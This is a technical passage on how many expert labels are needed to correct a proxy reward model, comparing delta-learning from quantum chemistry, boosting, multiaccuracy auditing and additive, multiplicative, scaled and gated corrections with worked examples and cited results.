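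According to Huang and von Lilienfeld's review, delta-learning with noise-free data and a good baseline generally lowers the whole learning curve by a constant amount on logarithmic axes, but with a crude baseline such as PM7, the gain shrinks as labels accumulate. Vinod and Zaspel (2024), in *Benchmarking Data Efficiency in Δ-ML and Multifidelity Models for Quantum Chemistry*, also found lower offsets and nearly constant slopes, with larger gains from better baselines. They add that the baseline has to run again for every new prediction. This takes negligible computation for the help desk's rule, but could take a substantial amount if the proxy is a large language model that reads every answer.

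*Implicit Delta Learning of High Fidelity Neural Network Potentials* (Thaler, Gabellini and colleagues, 2024) compared delta-learning with the other main way of using a proxy, which is to train one network to predict both approximate and accurate energies from a shared internal representation. This network does not need the approximate calculation when making predictions. It matched direct learning with 5 to 50 times fewer accurate labels, depending on the dataset. As labels increased, delta-learning kept a roughly constant advantage over direct learning, while the shared network's advantage shrank on molecules like those in training. But the shared network did better than delta-learning when labels were scarce, and it depended less on the quality of the approximate method. For a developer with a crude proxy and few labels, this favours using the proxy's scores as training data over adding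 a correction to its output.

In some cases nearly all of the gain comes from the residual's size. *Molecular Similarity in Machine Learning of Energies in Chemical Reaction Networks* (Gugler and Reiher, 2025) studied 401 structures that can turn into one another through chemical reactions. About half the test structures were stable molecules and half were transition states, the short-lived arrangements at the top of the energy barrier between two molecules. The target was CCSD(T), often called the gold standard of quantum chemistry. The baselines were Hartree-Fock, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others, and the DFT method PBE.

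The energies formed two clusters, one for each kind of structure, so a learner could get a fair result by always guessing the midpoint. Comparing that guess with the final error separates the size of each residual from how much the learner discovered about it:

| What the model learns | Error of the midpoint guess (hartree) | Final error (hartree) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full energy | about 0.07 | 0.04 | 43% |
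| The residual from Hartree-Fock | 0.02 | 0.016 | 20% |
| The residual from DFT | 0.01 | 0.007 | 30% |

The DFT correction was nearly six times as accurate as direct learning, but only because it started from a smaller error. Direct learning removed a larger share of its initial error than either correction did. The Hartree-Fock correction needed about 200 labels just to match the midpoint guess. Gugler and Reiher likewise attribute the gain to the smaller discrepancy. They also find that Hartree-Fock's close theoretical relationship to the target did not make the residual easier to learn.

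A Hartree-Fock correction trained only on stable molecules had an error below 0.01 hartree on other stable molecules, but its error on transition states stayed near 0.05 hartree however many labels were added. The inputs describing a transition state were very similar to those describing the molecules on either side of the barrier, even though the residuals were different. So an additive correction, like an adapter, fails if its inputs omit the distinction it needs to learn.

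### What changes when the labels come from experts

Delta-learning benefits from features of chemistry that rewards may lack. The baseline and the target approximate the same equation, and chemists know roughly which methods are more accurate and why. Ramakrishnan and von Lilienfeld also assume that the baseline already ranks molecules in much the same order as the target. A proxy reward that counts shared words has no such connection to whether an answer is correct. A language model trained on human ratings might be closer to a good baseline, but a developer would have to test this, for example by measuring what share of the proxy's initial error the first few hundred labels remove. That share differed greatly between B3LYP and PM7.

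The other feature is that repeating a calculation gives almost exactly the same number. Vinod and Zaspel could therefore set the penalty that prevents overfitting to 10⁻¹⁰, which is so small that the model reproduces its training labels almost perfectly. A reward model trained this way would also reproduce the mistakes in the experts' labels.

Noise also weakens the benefit of a small residual. Suppose the reward has a variance of 1 and depends on 1,000 uncorrelated features. A proxy with the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 leaves a residual of variance 0.2, spread evenly over all the features. Let V be the variance of the function to be learned, σ² the noise in the labels and d the number of features. With the best squared penalty, reaching a squared error of e takes about

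$$n=d\,\sigma^2\left(\frac1e-\frac1V\right)$$

labels. For σ² = 1, this gives:

| Target squared error | Full reward (V = 1) | Residual (V = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 99,000 | 95,000 |

The proxy saves 4,000 labels in both rows, or 44% of the total for the easier target and 4% for the harder one. If labels were noise-free and the typical (root mean square) error fell as n^(−1/2), learning the same residual would take one-fifth as many labels at every target.

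For the same reason, the factor ξ probably overstates the gain from a small residual when labels are noisy. If a residual of smoothness 1 in two dimensions is halved in height, ξ implies that the squared error falls to a quarter. But with kernel smoothing, halving the residual reduces the error from averaging over distant labels, not the error from noise. With the best averaging distance, the squared error falls by half, so the developer needs a quarter as many labels for the same accuracy, rather than the sixteenth implied by ξ.

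## What boosting shows about learning leftover error

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that make many corrections in a row, whereas chemists usually correct a fast calculation only once. The learner fits a simple model, fits another to the leftover error, adds the two together and repeats. Boosting therefore shows how the leftover error changes as a learner removes the parts it can fit.

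Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, uses a spam filter as an example. The rule "if an email contains 'buy now', it is spam" misses most spam, but it does better than guessing, and rough rules like this are much easier to find than one accurate rule. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, gives extra weight to the emails earlier rules got wrong when it chooses each new rule. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules.

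### Boosting that starts from the proxy

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, extended boosting to any measure of fit, under the name gradient boosting. To use it with a proxy, we set the starting function F₀ to p. For squared error, round t is then

$$e_i=y_i-F_{t-1}(x_i),\qquad h_t=\arg\min_{h\in H}\sum_{i}\big(e_i-h(x_i)\big)^2,\qquad F_t=F_{t-1}+h_t$$

where H is the class of simple models. Suppose that at the help desk, a model in H can only pick one feature, "blunt" or "wrong", and add the same number to every answer that has it. To the four earlier answers we add E, which is long, polite and correct but hard to follow, and F, a blunt line that solves the customer's problem exactly.

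| Answer | Proxy | Expert | Leftover | After round 1 (wrong: −2) | After round 2 (blunt: +2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite, correct | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: polite, wrong | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| C: blunt, correct | 2 | 4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| D: blunt, wrong | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| E: polite, correct, unclear | 5 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F: blunt, correct, very clear | 2 | 5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
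| Mean squared error | | | 4 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

Round 1 lowers the wrong answers by 2, the average of their leftovers, because this removes more squared error than any change to the blunt ones. Round 2 raises the blunt answers by 2, which removes more error than round 1 did. This is because D is both blunt and wrong, and its two errors partly cancelled until round 1 corrected one of them.

A third round would lower the scores of the wrong answers by another point, leaving leftover errors of −1 on E and +1 on F. A fourth would raise the scores of all three blunt answers by a third of a point because of F alone. If the expert was in a generous mood when scoring F, the fourth round would make the scores of C and D less accurate.

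With comparisons, the learner fits each round to the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. If the expert preferred a to b, the comparison contributes +q to a and −q to b, where

$$q=1-\sigma\big(F_{t-1}(a)-F_{t-1}(b)\big)$$

The learner adds up these contributions for each answer and fits h_t to the totals. A comparison that the current model already predicts confidently contributes almost nothing.

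Suppose the expert prefers A to B, C to B, C to D and F to E, and each round moves one feature by 2 points. At the start B's total is −1.45 and D's is −0.5, so round 1 again lowers the wrong answers. Round 2 raises the blunt ones. The model gives the expert's choices these probabilities:

| Expert's choice | Proxy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| C over B | 5% | 27% | 73% |
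| C over D | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| F over E | 5% | 5% | 27% |

The fixed step matters here because B and D lose every comparison they appear in, so the likelihood keeps rising however far the learner lowers the wrong answers' scores. With so few comparisons, the developer has to limit the step size or the number of rounds.

### Is the correction a cheap second round?

Learning a correction to a proxy reward looks like a second round of boosting, with the proxy in place of the first model. This similarity doesn't show that the correction needs few labels.

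Boosting theory relies on a weak-learning condition. For AdaBoost, the condition is that however we reweight the training examples, H contains a rule with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, for some fixed γ > 0. The training error after T rounds is then at most exp(−2γ²T). With γ = 0.1, about 230 rounds bring this bound down to 1%. The condition requires some simple function to agree slightly with the leftover error in every round, which can be true even if the leftover error as a whole is more complicated than the original target.

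For squared error, let ρ be the correlation between the leftover error and the best function in H. If the learner can shift and scale that function freely, one round multiplies the mean squared error by 1 − ρ². A round therefore removes a quarter of the error when the correlation is 0.5, but only 1% when it is 0.1. Correlations usually fall as boosting continues, because the learner uses the most useful function it can find in each round.

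Suppose the correlation is 0.5 until three quarters of the reward's variance has been removed, and 0.1 after that. The first stage takes 5 rounds, and removing three quarters of the remaining variance takes another 138. A proxy that already explains three quarters of the variance would therefore replace only 5 of the 143 rounds. Schapire describes a bound for classifiers, due to Freund and Schapire, in which the number of labels needed to keep test error close to training error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. By that bound, the proxy would save about 3.5% of the labels. This percentage is only an illustration because the bound is loose, as boosting often doesn't overfit even after thousands of rounds.

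But a proxy can sometimes replace the difficult rounds instead of the easy ones. In the example from Du and colleagues, the proxy supplies a rapidly oscillating curve and leaves a straight line to learn. A learner without the proxy would need many rounds to fit the curve, but it can fit the line in one. A proxy trained on plentiful data that is easy to collect has a better chance of supplying the difficult part than one that somebody wrote quickly.

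Starting from the proxy changes boosting's predictions only if the developer stops early or the proxy contains something that sums of functions in H cannot reproduce. On the six answers, the help desk's rule equals 5 − 3 × (blunt), so these sums can reproduce it exactly if H also lets the learner add a constant to every answer. Boosting for enough rounds then gives the same predictions whether it starts from the proxy or from zero, for the same reason as in the least-squares identity given earlier.

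### Later rounds fit more noise

Each round removes some of the real error but none of the expert's inconsistency, so noise makes up a growing share of the leftover error and the next useful function becomes harder to find. If H contains N functions unrelated to the leftover error, the best of them will still correlate with it by chance, at about √(2 ln(2N)/n) for n labels. A useful function with correlation ρ stands out only when n is more than about 2 ln(2N)/ρ².

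The table assumes 1,000 functions, label noise of variance 1, and a best function whose correlation with the real error stays at 0.5 throughout:

| Variance of the real error left | Noise as a share of the leftover | Labels needed to find the best function |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | 122 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 304 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1,277 |

The real error is equally simple in every row, yet the number of labels rises seventeenfold. A developer with a good proxy starts in one of the lower rows, while a learner without one starts at the top and has to pass through those same rows to become as accurate. Developers normally reuse the same labels in every round, so the 1,277 labels collected for the last row are also enough for the first three. In this simplified picture, skipping the early rounds saves computation but hardly any labels.

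Schapire reports that boosting seems especially susceptible to noise. AdaBoost keeps increasing the weight of examples it gets wrong, and the examples with the highest weight often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous. A developer can therefore ask the expert to rescore the answers with the largest leftover errors before fitting another round.

### Hand-written rules combined with boosting

Schapire, Rochery and colleagues (2002) developed a method for combining scarce labels with a hand-made score that was easy to build (*Incorporating Prior Knowledge into Boosting*). The problem arose in AT&T telephone systems that had to identify what a caller wanted. The developers needed labelled calls to train the classifier but couldn't collect real calls until the system was running (Schapire, 2013, *Advances in Boosting*).

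An expert first writes rules that connect keywords to categories, such as "bill" to billing questions. The rules give each call x a guessed probability p(x) that it belongs to a category. Boosting then minimises

$$\sum_i \ln\big(1+e^{-y_iF(x_i)}\big)+\eta\sum_i \mathrm{RE}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,\sigma(F(x_i))\big)$$

where yᵢ is +1 if the call belongs to the category and −1 if it doesn't. The first term measures the fit to the labels. The second is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the rule's, and η sets its weight. Alshawi, Di Fabbrizio and colleagues (2008), in *Spoken Language Understanding That Incorporates Prior Knowledge into Boosting*, the AT&T patent on the method, describe a simple way to do this. The developer adds two copies of every training call, one with the category attached and one without, and weights them according to the rule.

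How long the rule stays useful depends on η. Suppose the classifier treats all calls that mention a bill alike, and a share k of the labelled ones are billing questions. The probability that minimizes the combined loss is then (k + ηp)/(1 + η), a weighted average of k and the rule's guess p. If the true share is 60%, the rule guesses 90% and η = 1, this average has a smaller expected squared error than the labels alone only when there are fewer than 8 labelled calls. If the rule guesses 70%, the limit rises to 72. Above the limit, the rule increases the expected error unless the developer lowers η, because both sums in the loss grow with the number of calls and the rule's weight in the average stays the same.

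Schapire and colleagues tested the method on news headlines and on calls to AT&T. In his overviews, Schapire compares the rules alone, the labels alone and the combination, with up to about 1,600 training sentences for a call-routing service called "How may I help you" and about 3,000 examples for a help desk. He shows the results as learning curves and gives no figure for the labels saved at either end of the range. *Boosting with prior knowledge for call classification* (2005) reports experiments on four datasets and concludes that prior knowledge can substantially improve performance. These results support using a rough rule when labels are scarce, but they don't show that the rule's errors were simpler than the task, because averaging two imperfect estimates can help even when the difference between them has no structure.

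### Errors that no small model can predict

Boosting stops improving when no function in H correlates with the leftover error. Russell Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, proved in 1995, describes a case where this must happen.

Suppose the true reward only divides answers into good and bad, and every model up to a certain size is wrong on at least a share δ of them. The lemma states that there is a sizeable set of answers on which all much smaller models barely beat guessing. In the version used in *Hardness Amplification* (Kabanets and Akbari, 2011), this set contains at least 2δ of all answers, and the smaller models are right on at most a share 1/2 + ε/2 of it. If δ is 10%, the set contains at least 20% of all answers. Guessing on 20% of all answers gets half of those wrong, which is 10% of the total, so a model could make all its errors there and none elsewhere. The restriction to much smaller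 models is substantial, since for ε = 0.1 one version of the lemma covers only models about 460 times smaller, ignoring constants.

Boosting gives one way to prove this. Suppose no such set exists. Then on every sizeable set of answers, some small model would do noticeably better than guessing, which is a form of the weak-learning condition. Boosting could combine these small models into a larger one that is wrong on less than δ of the answers, contradicting the assumption that no model of that size is that accurate. Klivans and Servedio (2003), in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, established this connection by showing that Impagliazzo's construction of the hard set can be viewed as a boosting algorithm.

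Suppose a small proxy is wrong on exactly 10% of the answers, and no larger model does better. On the hard set the proxy barely beats guessing, so nearly all its errors must be there. A small correction can't predict which of the proxy's verdicts on that set are wrong. If it could, reversing those verdicts would give a small model that does well on the hard set, which the lemma rules out.

For example, a clause in the customer's contract might determine whether a refund promise is right. A small model that only counts words in the answer will do little better than guessing on such cases, however many labels it gets. The developer needs a larger model or a new input, such as the contract.

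The lemma implies much less about a crude proxy. The help desk's rule is far from the best model of its size because it omits a term, and a small correction can supply that term if the learner can check whether an answer is correct. The lemma also concerns model size, not labels, and the hard set is just as hard for a small model that ignores the proxy. The lemma is therefore no reason to drop the proxy, but it shows how a proxy with 90% accuracy can leave exactly the part of the reward that is hard to learn.

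### Correcting only the errors a simple model can find

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, accept this limit and correct an existing predictor only where a simple model can predict its errors. The predictor f estimates the probability that a yes/no label y is 1. It is multiaccurate for a class C of test functions if, for every c in C,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big]\le\alpha$$

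If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this limits how far predictions for that group can be too high on average. Including −c in the class also limits how far they can be too low.

The method is boosting with the existing predictor as the starting function. A simple learner, which Kim and colleagues call the auditor, fits the predictor's error, f − y, on a small labelled set. It searches all the inputs together, then the predicted positives and predicted negatives separately, since the predictor may make different mistakes on each. If the auditor's function h correlates with the error by more than α, the method lowers the predictions where h is positive and raises them where h is negative. Otherwise the method stops. The method needs only the predictor's outputs, so a company could apply it to a model rented from someone else.

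Leaving out logarithms and the dependence on the confidence level, the number of labels that suffices is of order

$$\frac{\ell_0\,d(C)}{\alpha^4}$$

where ℓ₀ is the initial predictor's loss and d(C) measures the size of the auditor's class. A better starting predictor lowers the bound, because the method needs fewer rounds. The complexity of the true labels does not appear, but the bound covers only the absence of errors that C can detect. To guarantee accuracy on a group, Kim and colleagues have to assume that C contains a function close to the true labels on that group. The guarantee then depends on how simple the target is, as it would for a learner starting from scratch.

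Their main experiment uses a neural network that classifies faces as male or female. It was 98.4% accurate on test photographs from the collection it learned from, which has over 200,000 images. On PPB, a set of photographs balanced by gender and skin colour, it did much worse. Kim and colleagues corrected it with 855 labelled images and tested it on 415 people:

| Error on PPB | Original | Corrected | Last two layers retrained |
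|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The method stopped after five rounds. Kim and colleagues didn't give the auditor anyone's gender or skin colour, although the image features it used carry information about skin colour. The images it flagged most strongly were all of women in the first round and all of dark-skinned women in the second. Dark-skinned women make up about a fifth of the data, so the second round's correction had fewer relevant labels.

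Retraining the network's last two layers on the same 855 images worked better than the correction, which supports the case for reusing a proxy's internal structure. With much smaller labelled sets, the correction sometimes did better than retraining.

On a second collection, LFW+a, the correction cut the error for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised it for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues report that the overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. But men are 79% of that collection, so the figures for men and women average to 4.9%, which would make the overall gain much smaller. The "do no harm" guarantee that Kim and colleagues prove allows a group's error to triple, plus a further margin, so a developer should still check the groups on which the proxy already did well.

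They also varied the auditor's inputs. On PPB, features from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct faces gave an error of 3.9%, compared with 4.3% and 5.1% for features from the classifier's last two layers. The classifier may have discarded details, such as skin colour, that would have helped the auditor find its mistakes. The evidence is less clear on LFW+a, where features from the classifier's second-to-last layer gave 4.5%, worse than the reported 4.1% but better than 4.9%.

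A third test, on predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, comes closer to comparing a correction with learning from scratch. The initial network was trained on data from 27,145 people, and the auditor, a small decision tree, used data from another 3,017. The corrected network was more accurate overall than four new networks trained on the auditor's data, one for each combination of race and gender. But splitting 3,017 people four ways left each new network with few labels. The corrected network's advantage came largely from the initial network's training on nine times as many correct labels, of the same kind the auditor used, whereas a proxy reward by definition is not trained on such labels.

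## Additive, multiplicative and gated corrections

Boosting adds its corrections to the current score, but a developer can also combine a correction with a proxy in other ways. In the earlier example of a proxy with every score reversed, an additive correction is as complex as the proxy, but a multiplicative correction only requires learning the number −1. The proxy's error is the same in both cases, so the number of labels needed depends partly on the form of the correction.

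### What each form leaves to learn

Du and colleagues describe this choice with a transformation function G(a, b). Here a is the proxy's score for an answer, b is the value of a learned function for the same answer, and G(a, b) is the resulting estimate of the true reward. For any fixed a, G must be invertible in b, so that each true reward corresponds to exactly one value of b. The developer chooses G, which leaves this function to learn:

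$$w_G(x)=G^{-1}_{p(x)}\big(r(x)\big)$$

In other words, we set G(p, b) equal to r and solve for b:

- If G(a, b) = a + b, then b = r − p, the residual.
- If G(a, b) = ab, then b = r/p, the ratio of the true reward to the proxy.
- If G(a, b) = αa + b for some number α, then b = r − αp, the residual from a scaled proxy.
- If G(a, b) = b, then b = r. The developer ignores the proxy and learns the full reward.

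To learn w_G, the developer converts each label y into a noisy value of w_G (y − p or y/p, for example), fits a model to those values and puts the model's output into G. The earlier bound for kernel smoothing holds for any G that meets Du and colleagues' conditions, with the smoothness of w_G replacing that of the residual. So the developer should look for the G that makes w_G smoothest.

A gated correction has the form (1 − s)p + sc, where s(x) is a switch between 0 and 1 and c(x) is a replacement score. It doesn't quite fit the framework, because many pairs of s and c produce the same reward. For example, if the proxy gives 5 and the expert gives 2, then s = 1 with c = 2 fits, but so does s = 1/2 with c = −1. The ambiguity disappears if s can only be 0 or 1, because s is then 1 wherever the proxy is wrong, and c is the true reward there.

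To compare the forms, let p be a network that the help desk has trained on a million customer ratings, with a thousand weights, and let z be a simple function with only a few unknown numbers. Here are four ways the expert might differ from the network:

- The expert agrees with the network but takes 3 points off every wrong answer, so r = p + z, where z = −3 × (wrong).
- The expert gives credit in proportion to the share z of the customer's questions that the answer deals with, so r = pz.
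- The expert takes points off wrong answers, and the network's scores are also on half the right scale, so r = 2p + z.
- The network's scores are fine except on refunds, where they mean nothing. There the expert gives 4 to an answer that follows company policy and 1 to any other, so r = z for refunds and r = p elsewhere.

| True reward | Additive: r − p | Multiplicative: r/p | Scaled: r − αp | Gated: s and c |
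|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + z | z | 1 + z/p | z, with α = 1 | s = 1, c = p + z |
| pz | p(z − 1) | z | p(z − α) | s = 1, c = pz |
| 2p + z | p + z | 2 + z/p | z, with α = 2 | s = 1, c = 2p + z |
| z for refunds, p elsewhere | z − p for refunds, 0 elsewhere | z/p for refunds, 1 elsewhere | z − αp for refunds, (1 − α)p elsewhere | s = 1 for refunds, c = z |

For a learner that sees only the text of the answer, any entry that contains p is about as complicated as the proxy. So for each reward, only one form leaves just z to learn. The exception is p + z, which the scaled form also handles because the additive form is the scaled form with α = 1. Fixing α in advance means learning only one fewer number.

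These differences shrink if the learner receives p(x) as an input and can multiply inputs together, because p(z − 1) is then nearly as easy to express as z. But allowing products of all the inputs makes the function class larger, which choosing the right form avoids.

### Multiplying the proxy

When p, w and r are all positive, r = pw becomes

$$\log r=\log p+\log w$$

A multiplicative correction w is additive on a logarithmic scale, so the earlier results about sparse and smooth residuals apply to log w. For example, if each of three defects halves an answer's value, log w is a sum of three terms, each with a weight of −0.69.

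Taking logarithms of noisy labels causes a bias, however. Suppose an answer's true reward is 4 and the expert scores it 2 or 6 equally often. The average of the two logarithms corresponds to a score of 3.46, and collecting more labels doesn't bring it any closer to 4. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Affine Model Transformation*, prove a general version of this. They require a differentiable, invertible transformation to give the correct average reward for every possible distribution of labels. The only functions that qualify have the form

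$$g_1(p)+g_2(p)\,g_3(x)$$

The additive, scaled and multiplicative forms all follow this pattern, but the logarithm doesn't. The theorem covers squared error, and Minami and colleagues note that other transformations can work better under other measures of fit, so it doesn't establish which transformation works best for comparisons.

Dividing by the proxy avoids the bias but magnifies the noise where the proxy's score is small. If y = pw + e, then y/p = w + e/p. If the noise has variance 1, the ratio's variance is 0.04 where p = 5 and 4 where p = 0.5, so estimating w from low-scoring answers takes a hundred times as many labels as estimating it from high-scoring ones. Suppose half the answers have each score and w is the same for all of them. Averaging the ratios then takes about 25 times as many labels as choosing w to minimise the sum of (y − pw)². The second method weights each ratio by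 p², which is sensible because an error in w matters less where the proxy's score is small.

Neither method helps where p is zero, because pw is then zero for any w. w also has to change abruptly as p crosses zero. If the true reward is 1 and the proxy gives 0.1 to one answer and −0.1 to another, w must be 10 for the first and −10 for the second. *Variable-fidelity modeling (VFM)*, a documentation page for the engineering software SMT, also warns of problems when a value of the low-fidelity model is close to zero. The theory of Du and colleagues requires the proxy to stay away from zero, and their experiments use (p + α)w, with a constant α chosen by testing on held-out labels.

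Comparisons also don't determine where zero is, but adding 10 to every proxy score changes the corrected score from pw to pw + 10w. A multiplicative correction therefore makes sense only if the developer first gives zero a meaning, for instance by making it the score of an answer that doesn't help at all.

### A proxy on the wrong scale

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the reward, because the difference in reward between two answers determines how often the expert prefers the better one. A proxy can therefore rank answers perfectly and still be on the wrong scale.

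For example, suppose the help desk trains the proxy on comparisons by crowd workers, who agree with the expert about which answers are better and by how much but choose less consistently. Where the expert's choices imply a lead of 2 (choosing the better answer 88% of the time), the workers' choices imply a lead of 1 (73%). If their choices halve the lead for every pair, a proxy that fits them perfectly satisfies r = 2p. The additive residual is then p, which is as hard to learn as the residual of the reversed proxy.

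The solution is to fit the scale as well:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[p(a)-p(b)\big]+g(a)-g(b)\Big)$$

The proxy's lead is now an input to a logistic regression, with coefficient α, rather than a fixed offset. When α = 2 and g = 0, about 240 comparisons in which the proxy's lead is 1 give an estimate of α with a standard error of 0.2. By the rates from Yao and colleagues, learning a thousand weights to the same accuracy would take about a thousand times as many labels as learning one. For numerical labels, *Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Based on Single Linear Regression* (2017) uses the same idea, adding the low-fidelity model to the regression as an extra column so that least squares estimates the scale and the correction together.

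The proxy p and 2p rank answers identically, but the proxy's scale affects which answer is picked once there is something else to correct. Suppose r = 2p − 4 × (wrong), and every labelled pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one that the proxy scores 1 point higher. The true lead of the wrong answer is 2 − 4 = −2. If the proxy's weight α is fixed at 1, the learner matches this by giving "wrong" a weight of −3, because 1 − 3 = −2. Now suppose the proxy scores a wrong answer 2.5 points higher than a correct one because it is much better in other ways. Its true lead is 5 − 4 = 1, so the expert usually prefers it, but the corrected proxy gives it a lead of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and picks the correct answer.

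Allowing α to vary fixes this only if the proxy's lead varies between the labelled pairs. When every lead is 1, the comparisons determine only the sum of α and the weight on "wrong", which is −2. Suppose we add pairs in which the wrong answer leads by 3 under the proxy and by 2 under the true reward. Then only α = 2 and a weight of −4 fit both kinds of pair, since 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.

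The correct scale depends partly on how consistently the expert chooses, which the developer can learn only from labels. Dividing the proxy by its standard deviation, as Cao and colleagues do, is therefore not enough to find it. It is best to fit α and a sparse g together and to leave α out of the penalty, which would pull it towards zero. This also mostly avoids the problem with the variance-minimising scale described earlier, because a scale that made hundreds of correct weights slightly wrong would incur a penalty on each of them.

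### Scale factors in engineering models

Engineers often have a slow, accurate simulation and a fast, approximate one, and have long combined the two with a scale factor and an additive correction. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, worked with two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In the notation used here, their model is

$$r(x)=\rho\,p(x)+\delta(x)$$

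where ρ is the scale factor and δ, the discrepancy, is whatever error is left after scaling. They treat the unknown functions as Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at nearby inputs are usually similar. The model is still in use. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of the field and fits ρ along with the model's other settings.

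Park, Haftka and Kim (2018), in *Low-fidelity scale factor improves Bayesian multi-fidelity prediction*, investigated why the scale factor helps so much. They measure how hard a discrepancy is to learn by its bumpiness:

$$B(\delta)=\int|\delta''(x)|^2\,dx$$

Bumpiness is high if the function bends often or sharply. A scale factor can reduce the discrepancy's bumpiness by making its waves smaller or by removing them. In one of their one-dimensional examples, a scale factor of 2.5 left the discrepancy wavy but much smaller, and the prediction error after learning from four accurate values fell by a factor of more than 8. In another, a scale factor of 2 turned a wavy discrepancy into a straight line, which four values were enough to learn almost perfectly.

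They also tested formulas with several inputs. One gives the flow of water through a borehole as a function of its radius, its length and how easily water passes through it. The approximate version replaces 2π with 5 and changes one other constant. The ratio of 2π to 5 is 1.26, and from 7 accurate and 90 approximate values, the method estimated a scale factor of 1.25 in essentially all of 100 repetitions. Applying this factor made the discrepancy about 100 times smaller. Along one line through the inputs, it reduced the prediction error from 4.47 to 0.06.

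The last example, which uses a standard six-input test problem called the Hartmann 6 function, is more informative about how to choose the scale. Park and colleagues had 42 accurate values and 420 approximate ones. When they chose the scale that brought the approximate function as close as possible to the accurate one, they usually got about 1.03. Their main method, which tends to make the discrepancy less bumpy, usually gave about 1.49, and its predictions had about 20% less error. The larger scale helped by making the discrepancy vary less, not by making it smaller. A large but nearly constant discrepancy takes few labels to learn, as with the constant shifts in the chemistry results.

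The accurate values in these experiments have no noise, and the approximate functions are altered copies of the accurate ones, so a scale factor was likely to do well. I expect smaller gains when the labels come from inconsistent experts. Still, a scale factor adds only one parameter to fit, so the scaled form is a better default than plain addition unless the developer has very few labels.

A single scale factor isn't enough if the relation between proxy and reward varies across the inputs. Nasr, Elham and Sheikh (2026) make this criticism of Kennedy-O'Hagan-style models in *MAST*. The refund example is an extreme case, since the correct scale is 1 for most answers and no scale works for refunds.

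### Replacing the proxy in one region

A gated correction can also be written as an additive one:

$$(1-s)\,p+s\,c=p+s\,(c-p)$$

The correction replaces the proxy with c in the region where s = 1 and is zero elsewhere. The developer needs labels both to find this region and to learn c.

Suppose the proxy fails on 1% of answers. A developer then needs about 300 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and a single surprising score might be noise. Now suppose there are N candidate regions, each covering 1% of answers, and the proxy is too high by 2 on average in one of them. The noise has variance 1. With m labels in each region, the largest average error that arises by chance is about √(2 ln(2N)/m). When N is 1,000, the developer needs about 8 labels in the true region for its average error to exceed this with 95% probability, which means about 770 random labels overall.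 With a million candidates, the figures are about 12 and 1,240. Most of these labels are needed because the region is rare, since searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the total by only about 60%.

Learning the replacement accurately can take many more labels. If c is a single number, 100 labels inside the region give a standard error of 0.1. Only one random answer in a hundred falls there, so the developer has to label about 10,000 answers, or about 11,700 to be 95% sure of getting at least 100 in the region. If c has ten unknown weights instead of one, the same accuracy takes about 100,000 labels.

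Whether a developer needs this accuracy depends on which error they want to reduce. Averaged over all answers, the uncorrected proxy's squared error is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. The 8 labels that were enough to identify the region also reduce the error inside it from 4 to about 0.125, and the average over all answers to about 0.001. Only a developer who needs accurate scores inside the region has to continue to 10,000 labels. That may well include anyone who trains a policy on the reward, because training can make rare answers common. Labelling answers chosen from the suspected region would take far fewer labels than labelling at random.

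The covering-number counts used earlier do not capture this labeling requirement because they concern the average error over all answers. For quantities between 0 and 1, a proxy that fails on 1% of answers already has an average error of at most 0.01, so a guarantee that the average error is at most 0.1 does not show whether the correction works.

Training s and c together also fails if the switch starts closed and the replacement starts equal to the proxy (s = 0, c = p), which seems a natural choice because the corrected score then starts out equal to the proxy. A small change in s changes the corrected score in proportion to c − p, and a small change in c changes it in proportion to s. Both are zero at this starting point, so gradient-based training never moves away from it. The developer can avoid this by starting with a different replacement, or by first searching for a group of answers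 with large residuals, as the auditor of Kim and colleagues does.

Nasr and colleagues set the gate with a formula instead of learning it. Near expert-labelled inputs, their method relies mainly on a model fitted to the expert labels alone. Further away, it relies on the proxy plus a learned correction. If an expert label takes ten times the resources of a proxy value and only one labelled input is close enough to count, the corrected proxy gets a weight of √d, where d is the rescaled distance to that input. The weight is 20% at a distance of 0.04 and 50% at 0.25. They report a marked improvement over existing methods on synthetic tests. Setting the gate this way takes no extra labels, but the gate depends only on where the labels are, not on where the proxy is wrong. If the proxy fails on refunds and the expert has labelled no answers about refunds, the method will still rely on the corrected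 proxy for those answers.

### Comparing the forms on data

Du and colleagues compared the forms on the two robot-arm datasets described earlier, using 320 observations to train the proxy. Their additive form includes a scale, αp + g, and their multiplicative form is (p + α)w. The earlier table gave results for kernel ridge regression. These are the mean squared errors with kernel smoothing:

| Labels | No proxy | Scaled proxy plus g | Multiplicative |
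|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| 40 | 0.066 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 160 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
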